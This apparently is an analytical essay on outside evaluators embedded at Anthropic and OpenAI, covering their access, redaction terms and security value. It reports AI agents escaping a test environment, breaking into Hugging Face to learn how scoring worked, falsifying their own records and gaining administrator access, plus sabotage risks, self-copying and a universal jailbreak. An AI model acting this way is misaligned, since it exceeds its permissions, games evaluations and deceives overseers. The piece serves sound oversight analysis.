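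For that assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR may have done the work under a separate agreement. If so, readers cannot tell from an evaluator's tier how much a particular report leaves out.

METR may also object less often than it could. According to a reader's comment on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier pilot assessment, METR acknowledged in a footnote that it had applied a "relatively high bar" before pushing back on companies' redactions.

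A report on the security of model weights would probably be redacted at least as heavily, and with better reason. The public might see little more than METR's conclusion and its assurance that the evidence supports it. But redaction need not stop engineers from fixing the problems, because METR can give them the full details. METR's presence could therefore make Anthropic safer without giving outsiders much evidence of the improvement.

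### How the terms came about

In September, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in talks with evaluators, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express that cited two people familiar with the talks. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on. Anthropic announced its terms with METR a week later.

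One of Reuters' sources said the companies were discussing two precautions to keep evaluators from carrying secrets to rivals. The developer's employees could watch the evaluators work, and an evaluator embedded at one developer could be barred from working at another at the same time.

The first precaution would make it harder to copy documents unnoticed, but it would also make the visits less useful, because an engineer is unlikely to admit to a shared password in front of a minder from her own company. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The second precaution can work only for individuals, because METR as an organisation evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI.

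METR's rules against leaks set six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only a closed group inside METR may know (METR, 2026). The rules mainly address leaks in conversation and through computer systems, but they also limit what any one insider could give away. As written, they are a sensible response to the companies' fear of leaks, but attackers targeted METR's own systems in 2026.

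Anthropic told Reuters that the claim that it sought significant control did not accurately characterise all of its discussions. It said it had made clear in current talks with evaluators it already knew that they control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. With new firms, it said, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models work and built a relationship with the company. This reply does not rule out the anonymous sources' account, because its assurances cover current talks with known evaluators and it confirms that Anthropic wants the right to approve new firms' reports.

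Some older contracts were also strict. Reuters saw one that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are ordinary in business, but an evaluator bound by one could find a serious flaw and be unable to warn anyone outside the company.

### The reviews before October 2026

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work for a year before it got an office there. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Several of the nine routes Anthropic considered are security failures in which the model is the insider. The model might poison its successors' training data, plant backdoors in code, leak information to damage the company,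 or copy itself outside the company.

In August 2025, Anthropic gave a small group at METR a draft, marked with the redactions it planned to make. METR sent the company a list of assumptions to confirm. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that it could catch any misrepresentation. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose beliefs were broadly consistent with the company's answers. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into the newer models.

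Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement and changed nothing. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. But METR relied mainly on material that Anthropic supplied and on one employee's account, so a developer that wanted to mislead METR could probably have done so.

The process worked better at catching honest mistakes. Anthropic first told METR that it had put only negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of misbehaviour. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Written questions and calls were enough to prompt this correction, though an embedded evaluator might have found the error sooner.

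One of METR's criticisms was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of poisoning its training data. METR noted that the difficulty probably depends on the company's precautions, and thought that without any, models that already existed might be able to sabotage the data. It also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into documenting incidents and share the records with reviewers. This would help security reviewers too, because many breaches start with a small irregularity that somebody noticed but did not write down.

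METR's *Updates*, its dated list of publications, shows how the work continued in 2026:

- March: a review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.
- May: a review of the February risk report's section on automated research.
- September: a summary of METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.
- October and November: reviews of two sections of the August risk report.

The harshest verdict described here was on the February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the results were weak evidence of the overall level of risk because of the sample size, the framing of the questions and other problems. METR could therefore criticise Anthropic in public before getting employee-like access.

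METR's freedom to publish still depended on the agreement for each piece of work. Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic had an opportunity to review and edit the summary of the Opus 5.5 evaluation, although METR approved the final text. This was about three weeks before Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's publications.

### Whether METR's presence has changed Anthropic's security

Anthropic does not appear to have published any security change that it attributes to METR's presence. The closest evidence is from March 2026, when METR (2026) reported that a three-week test inside Anthropic had found several weaknesses, some of which had since been fixed. This supports the hypothesis that presence improves security, but it is stronger evidence about hiring a tester than about embedding an evaluator with a general brief. As the tester, METR also has some interest in showing that its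 tests are useful.

The lack of any announcement since October is weak evidence that nothing has changed. METR's team had been in place for only about a month by mid-November, and companies rarely announce a repair that would tell attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic might also fix a flaw that METR pointed out and describe the fix as routine maintenance. Outsiders cannot tell whether that month led to any useful repairs unless METR or Anthropic publishes what METR found and what Anthropic did about it.

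Tom's Guide reported in October that METR was investigating Claude's escapes from sealed test environments. If the investigation leads Anthropic to change its evaluation environments, and Anthropic says so, outsiders could attribute that improvement to METR. But it would be an improvement in containing models, and would reveal little about how well Anthropic protects its weights from theft.

### Six people at a large company

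Jacob Krell's complaint that six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory is partly about how small the team is relative to the company. Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, put Anthropic's workforce at 3,000 in December 2025, which would mean one METR evaluator for every 500 employees. The company may well have grown since. Krell also argued in Global Security Mag that evaluators with employee-level access have as much to read as an employee does. He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with risk reviews, training records and incident reports while it also designs its own evaluations. He wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable, and until then would treat the findings as pilot results.

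How much this matters depends on whether METR is there to find flaws or to certify that there are none. Suppose a company has 300 internal systems, one of which has a serious flaw, and six evaluators can examine 30 systems in half a year. If they choose at random, they have a 10% chance of finding the flaw. If they know it is in one of the 60 systems that hold weights, training data or passwords, and choose only from those, the chance rises to 50%. A worried engineer who tells them where to look could raise it further.

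A small team can be worth having, especially if employees trust it. But if it examines 30 of the 60 sensitive systems and finds nothing, it still knows nothing about the other 30. A team of six could therefore show that Anthropic falls short of a security level much more easily than it could show that Anthropic meets one.

In a statement quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR said its report would describe the "scope, access, and other limitations" of its work. That answers Krell's charge of presenting sampling error as assurance, as long as readers look at them.

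### Faculty's other business with Anthropic

Accenture could easily supply more than six people. It had about 799,000 employees when it announced that Faculty would lead a team of embedded evaluators at Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this area. But Accenture sells AI services to businesses, so it profits when its clients adopt AI, and it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Marc Warner, who leads the evaluators as Faculty's chief executive, is also Accenture's chief technology officer.

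The evaluators' open letter on commercial independence would rule out this kind of arrangement. It appears to be the letter that Reuters says more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It also calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The signatories' worry is understandable, because an evaluator whose employer hopes to sell Claude to its clients has a reason to describe Claude's failings gently, even if nobody at Anthropic asks her to.

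Accenture as a whole is too large to depend on Anthropic. Even if Anthropic paid its entire $1 billion to Accenture in equal instalments over five years, each year's payment would be less than 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. Faculty is much smaller and might depend on the work far more. The joint business group is harder to value than a fee because its worth depends partly on future sales.

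Anthropic's answer is to use several evaluators with different funding sources. Its agreement with Accenture is not exclusive, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reported that Anthropic was discussing trials with METR and other organisations that would use their own funding. When it appointed Faculty, Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for paying independent evaluators and no standards for their access or reporting. Faculty was then to be the first embedded evaluator, but by mid-October only METR had employee-like access. Reuters described Anthropic's other partnerships as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

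METR is financially independent of Anthropic and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it still needs access, which Anthropic controls. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A nonprofit might soften a report to keep its access, much as a consultancy might to keep a client.

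In security, these conflicts affect whether problems are made public more than whether they are fixed. Suppose a Faculty employee discovered that hundreds of people could copy Claude's weights. She would have good reason to tell Anthropic privately, and Anthropic would have good reason to remove the excess permissions, because a theft would hurt both companies. But her employer's commercial interests would affect whether the public learned how long those permissions had been in place.

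## OpenAI: a six-day investigation, then four outside assessors

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test and broke into Hugging Face. Because of this, OpenAI brought outside researchers onto its premises later that month. METR sent two employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and contracted Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to join them. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice and they spent six days there in all. They published their findings on 26 August.

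In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) answered seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI as the first visit began. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had received, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the set of test tasks had encouraged the behaviour. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

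### What the visitors could read

Their main evidence was a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This method probably overrepresented agents that joined the attack. The team asked how OpenAI had built the dataset and pointed out what was missing. OpenAI then ran a simpler search for every agent that had used the main message board, and on the third visit it provided 1,196 transcripts. The two sets overlapped, so the total was about 1,300.

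The message board was the other main source. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they had found a way to leave messages for one another. The team received more than 70,000 of their messages and files, and used these to test whether the transcripts were complete. It picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It estimated from this sample that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although most transcripts had small gaps.

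OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the messages would still have matched if the company had left the same agents out of both. The team could not remove this limitation in the test, but it saw no sign that OpenAI had redacted the transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but they could not search the company's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They could not question the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the model either.

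If the team had ended its investigation after two days, its report would have relied on 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. This is good evidence that investigators need enough time to find out what information they are missing, and a company willing to provide that information.

### What they concluded

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Because of mistakes in the benchmark, many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they looked for other ways to pass. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway.

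Some agents also worked on falsifying their own records. The team found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small, obvious experiments, but the team may have missed subtler ones. Anyone who investigates a break-in depends on logs that the intruder has not altered. In October, METR (2026) argued in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that companies should treat the tools that record what AI systems do as critical to security.

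### What they could not check

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which a model processes text. A million tokens of ordinary English is very roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. Three people could not read 1,300 such transcripts in six days, so AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. The three people inspected by hand a small number of passages that the agents picked out.

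The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but the team found that the agents were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The summaries also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent under study, which in one case made a plainly malicious act look harmless. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote after publication that the output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

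The investigation also had a conflict of interest, because the team used GPT-5.6 Sol to examine the evidence and the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The team caught no deliberate misreporting but was not confident that it would have. Still, Wijk and colleagues considered a similar investigation without AI help completely infeasible in the time they had, and reading a few dozen transcripts by hand would have left them unaware of most of what happened.

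The agreement with OpenAI set other limits, excluding the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repair. A security reviewer would have started with these subjects. The agreed period also ended on 13 July, so the visitors had no mandate to examine the later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI has said that agents compromised parts of that infrastructure and by 19 July had administrator permissions on one cluster (a group of linked computers). That intrusion bears more directly on the safety of OpenAI's model weights than the one at Hugging Face does.

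The full investigation METR proposed in late July would, according to The Decoder, trace misbehaviour back to the training that produced it and assess whether the developer's planned countermeasures would remove the cause. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was of this narrower kind.

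### What the visit added, and what changed afterwards

OpenAI's own report on the incident drew partly on the visitors' work, so outsiders cannot cleanly separate what each contributed. The visitors did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Their own report gave the public an outside estimate of how complete the evidence was and a detailed list of reasons to doubt the findings, both of which a company under investigation has little incentive to supply.

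OpenAI had agreed that the team could describe the general scope and terms of the visit, but it could still redact any other non-public information from the public report. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one, and the team paraphrased some of the others. The team stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the team's conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text.

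These terms were somewhat better than those of two months earlier. In June, when METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post.

Wijk and colleagues also admit to some restraint. They knew that embarrassing OpenAI could discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions.

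After the breach, OpenAI said it was strengthening its controls on agents, isolating its test environments further and investing more in the ability to intervene quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have attributed any of these changes to the visit, and it would probably have made most of them anyway after its agents broke into another company. Plans for repair were outside the scope of the visitors' report, so it cannot show whether the changes work. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring of misaligned behaviour and had found several new vulnerabilities.

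### Four agreements

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November cover longer work by more people. The table draws on Mother Jones, ITPro and thezvi, a newsletter that quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements at length. A dash means none of these sources gives the detail.

| Assessor | Subject | Team | Duration | Access | Publication rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people | Four months | Selected released and unreleased models; checkpoints; related training data; monitoring systems and flagged behaviour; staff chosen by OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
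| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | – | Checkpoints from that run; records of the model's behaviour in training and tests; monitoring records | – |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | – | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models; the tests and their results; safety documentation; staff approved by OpenAI | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
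| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Specialists in analysing model internals | – | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Publishes findings as the work goes on, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assignment is the most precisely defined. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that demanding tests do not elicit such behaviour, that models have not attempted it when used inside the company, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

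METR can set its own priorities within the one training run it examines. The run uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, so it is a sensible place to look for habits like those of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on agreement about its scope.

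Goodfire looks least like an auditor. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The newsletter likens the arrangement to contract work. OpenAI could still benefit a great deal, since its engineers can use what Goodfire finds without waiting for a public report.

None of the four mandates covers a person stealing weights or training data. Apollo might find that a model had tried to copy its own weights out of the company, because that would presumably count as an attempt to undermine its developers. OpenAI's description of the access includes monitoring records about models, but not lists of people who can reach the weights or alerts from intrusion-detection systems.

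### The attestation rule

Under its terms, Apollo may not publish information based on what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that somebody switched off a monitoring system for two weeks in September. Apollo cannot publish this on her word alone. It can check the monitoring records for a gap, and if it finds one, it no longer needs her testimony. If the records are unclear, it can ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, readers will learn that it would not confirm something, but they may not learn what it was.

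Such a rule is defensible because employees misremember, repeat rumours and describe systems they no longer work on, and a mistake in a published assessment is hard to retract. The rule also encourages assessors to look for documents, which are usually better evidence than recollections.

The weakness is that some of the most useful facts are never documented. Nobody records that a team routinely ignores an alert, or that a manager told people to skip a check before a deadline. OpenAI decides whether the public hears allegations like these. Asking for an attestation also tells the company that someone has talked, and OpenAI will often be able to guess who, because it knows whom the assessors have met. An engineer who foresees this may say nothing.

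OpenAI also controls much of what the assessors hear. Mother Jones reported that the company can withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", and that it selects the staff who talk to Apollo. In many cases it also approves each member of an assessor's team. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a weaker source that cites OpenAI's statements to the broadcaster NPR, describes a list of approved employees. Assessors may ask to speak to others but must involve OpenAI's management first.

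The choice of interviewees can matter even if everyone is honest. Suppose 10 of 200 engineers know about a shared password. An assessor who interviews 20 engineers at random has about a two-in-three chance of meeting at least one of those 10. If managers instead pick 20 senior people who explain things well, the chance could be much lower, because senior people may be less likely to use the password.

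A security department would see most of these restrictions as ordinary applications of least privilege. The right to withhold information because of security risks is more awkward, because evidence of weak security is almost always dangerous to disclose. If an assessor asked which servers lacked important updates, OpenAI could refuse on that ground.

### The September pledge

Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. Judging by the published terms, OpenAI has not yet done so. thezvi points out that these are short pilots, that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four assessors checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the main job Amodei had in mind for embedded evaluators.

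Mother Jones also cites METR's view, from October, that independent experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The magazine, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate.

OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase and says it worked out the procedures with input from the assessors, to balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. In a statement relayed by Pravda.ru, spokesperson Gaby Raila said that the industry had no established standards for embedded evaluations, and the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also argues that different investigations need different arrangements. In a passage quoted by ITPro, it says that some require sustained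 on-site work with sensitive systems, while others mostly examine released models or public documents.

OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, which calls for an independent auditor or evaluator but does not specify employee-level access. thezvi finds it plausible that the agreements satisfy the Accord but objects that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise. Nathan Calvin, a commentator thezvi quotes, calls METR's part extremely narrow but considers the collaborations a reasonable first step. His assessment seems fair, though it will be hard to defend if the next round has the same limits.

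OpenAI would also have had trouble staffing a larger programme immediately. CNBC (2026) reported in October that METR had fewer than 50 full-time employees, six of whom were already working at Anthropic. This shortage does not explain why the outside assessors who do come cannot read internal messages.

OpenAI's narrower terms reduce both the risk to the security of weights and data and the likely benefit. An assessor confined to one training run has access to fewer secrets that could leak. She is also much less likely to come across an old account or a forgotten copy of a model while following another lead.

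### Three dismissals

OpenAI's treatment of its employees also affects what assessors can learn. Around the start of October, it dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's visitors.

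OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. A spokesperson told CNBC that the policies covered "accessing and handling" such information, so the accusation may concern what they looked at as well as what they passed on. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduced a statement in which the company denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. The company also said that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in their public letter, and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith.

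Korbak gave a different account in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had said or when, and gave him nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI really dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

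Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter says he had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

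OpenAI has not said publicly what information was involved in the dismissals, who received it or whether its disclosure caused harm. The researchers have not shown that their safety work was the motive. The two accounts could be partly compatible, if Korbak told METR something that he thought the investigation required but a manager thought it did not. OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, as Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported, but that does not settle what happened this time.

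The dismissal's effect on other employees is hard to measure. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. This is second-hand testimony from someone with a grievance, but it is plausible, because employees who see the company's main contact with METR escorted from the building will think carefully before volunteering information to METR, whatever the reason for his dismissal.

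Korbak and Balesni later criticised the November agreements as well. Korbak thinks the agreements treat auditors as contractors hired for specific tasks. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access. He could not see why they had to after Altman's promise.

### Keeping secrets while answering questions

Even if OpenAI had handled the dismissals perfectly, it would face a conflict between protecting its algorithmic insights and cooperating with outside assessors. One of the best protections for those insights is that few people know them, and those few do not discuss them with outsiders. Assessors need to ask the same people how things were done, and those people may find it hard to distinguish a good assessor's questions from a spy's.

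The two purposes conflict most often when an assessor asks why something happened. Suppose METR wants to know why a model learned to look for ways around its instructions. A useful answer might describe which behaviour earned rewards, how often, and what the engineers changed when they noticed. It might also reveal the parts of the training recipe that a competitor would most want. The employee has a few seconds to decide how much to say, and if the company's rules are vague, she will find out only afterwards whether she decided correctly.

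Clear boundaries help more than general appeals to trust. Anthropic's terms with METR exclude a few named subjects and let staff discuss the rest as they would with a colleague. Employees can understand that rule before a conversation starts. The rule exposes more information, because an assessor may hear many things that turn out to be irrelevant, and Anthropic relies on METR to protect what its assessors hear.

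OpenAI's list of approved interviewees reduces the number of people who might reveal too much. It could also protect the employees on the list, who can show that the company authorised them to talk. But it leaves everyone else worse off. A junior engineer who has seen someone mishandle a model's weights would first have to persuade management to approve an interview, and that person might be her manager.

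A company could reduce the problem without disclosing its whole training recipe. It could write down which subjects employees may discuss with assessors, keep a record of the documents they share, and promise not to punish honest mistakes within those limits. It could also let any employee privately report security failures to an assessor, provided the assessor may tell only a few people at the company who can fix them. None of this would stop a dishonest employee from passing secrets to an assessor, but such an employee could also pass them to a competitor without an assessor's help.

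### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its four agreements, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. He alleges that it knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it misled the public about safety. He claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, meaning harm to a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on either claim.

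Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) traces the number to OpenAI, which, according to the complaint, told Bonta's office of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents while testing them. Nobody has confirmed that there were 80 cyberattacks.

The count is hard to interpret as a measure of security without knowing how serious the incidents were, how many tests OpenAI ran, and what it counted as a loss of control. OpenAI had been reviewing its agents' past activity for months, and a company that searches its logs carefully will find more incidents than one that does not. The figure therefore cannot show that OpenAI's test environments are worse than those of a competitor that has published no comparable number. If the complaint reports it correctly,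 the figure does suggest that the July breach was not an isolated lapse.

The complaint also alleges that agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. OpenAI's public account supports at least part of this, since it includes administrator permissions on a cluster. Of all the allegations, this one bears most directly on the security of model weights, because an agent with enough control of the right systems might be able to copy or alter them. The press accounts of the suit do not mention theft of weights.

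OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he says that OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. The independent reports presumably include METR's. If so, the company now cites the investigation as evidence of its openness, although the investigators had no mandate to assess its safeguards.

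The state seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The state may count violations differently. The requested court order could have more effect on security. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would require OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments.

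In August, METR's visitors had agreed not to investigate certain subjects, including whether the Hugging Face breach was part of a broader pattern. The public learned about the roughly 80 other incidents from the attorney general, whose office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. He can legally demand such information, while an assessor under the November terms can only request it.

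## Security flaws found by government testers working from outside

More than a year before California's subpoena, two government institutes were finding flaws in OpenAI's products with the company's consent. No published evidence shows that any of their testers worked in OpenAI's offices. Their results are a baseline for judging embedded evaluators, because if skilled outsiders with good access can find the same flaws as insiders, placing evaluators inside the company adds little to its security.

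### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models and advises developers on security. In July 2025, it worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for a customer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built, and the team then attacked the released product.

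CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take over the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the customer on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because of OpenAI's other protections. After further analysis, it built a proof-of-concept attack that combined them with a weakness particular to AI agents and worked about half the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried it on three customers would have had about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.5^3).

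OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. For comparison, a British minister quoted in Infosecurity Magazine said a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight. A day is fast, even though the comparison favors OpenAI, which was repairing one urgent problem in its own product.

These details come from OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the collaboration but refers readers to the companies' posts for specifics. OpenAI does not say whether CAISI retested the repair. The flaws were in the deployment environment and put customers' sessions at risk. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the flaws offered a route to the model weights.

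### Three months with the UK institute

From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, testers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to develop biological weapons. OpenAI gave them prototypes of safeguards it had not released, model variants without some of the usual guardrails, and its internal policy guidance. They could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse. AISI and OpenAI met roughly once a week. When AISI found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguard, sometimes built a special configuration for the next test, and let AISI try again.

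AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Different reports led OpenAI to change its software, correct how it enforced its policies, or retrain its classifiers. OpenAI found it especially useful that AISI tested the whole product as well as the model. Testing the product exposed configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. These errors resemble ordinary security flaws because the safeguard existed but some traffic bypassed it.

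OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have had this access, and that it had also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so some of the flaws would have been much harder for a criminal to find. According to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal attack then took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings, so an ordinary user who tried would probably have been banned before finding one.

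AISI and Anthropic both credit access for much of the testers' success. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* lists non-public tools and details of the safeguards among the things that helped. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its classifiers, with daily contact during critical phases. Anthropic showed the testers its classifiers' scores for each attempt, so they could tell when an attack was getting closer to succeeding. In response to one of their attacks, the company restructured its safeguards rather than patching a single hole. Anthropic also concluded that sustained work uncovers more complex flaws than a single evaluation does.

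Neither company ran a comparison, such as giving one team deep access and an equally skilled team none. Both also chose which successes to describe. But the reports are detailed enough to show that testers can work closely with a developer's engineers for months without being based at the company.

Testers working from outside can also face limits on what they publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company reviews and approves what its third-party assessors publish, although its terms with the two government institutes may differ.

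### A database that anyone could open

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, examined the defences of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek from outside the company, starting from its public web addresses. Wiz reports that within minutes they found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including customers' chats, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems.

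An intruder could have taken full control of the database and, depending on how DeepSeek had configured it, might have copied other files from the server. The researchers looked at what the database contained but ran no queries more intrusive than that. They told DeepSeek, which promptly closed off access to the database.

The oldest log entries dated from 6 January, and *DeepSeek database exposed highly sensitive information* (Paganini, 2025) described the discovery on 30 January. Other people may therefore have had about three weeks to find the database. CPO Magazine saw no clear sign of abuse but thought it very possible that someone had found the database before Wiz, because the search required only standard scanning.

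Wiz did not report finding model weights, but the secret keys might have opened other systems, and someone trying to steal weights could start with keys like these. An embedded evaluator might also have noticed the database if she had a complete list of DeepSeek's servers. An outside scan finds such a server whether or not it is listed, and DeepSeek could have run the scan itself every night.

### Testing in 2026

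Neither institute appears to have published a test of a developer's own network, weight storage or staff accounts in 2026. Their published work that year was mostly about what models can do and how well safeguards prevent misuse. For example, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got past its safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied.

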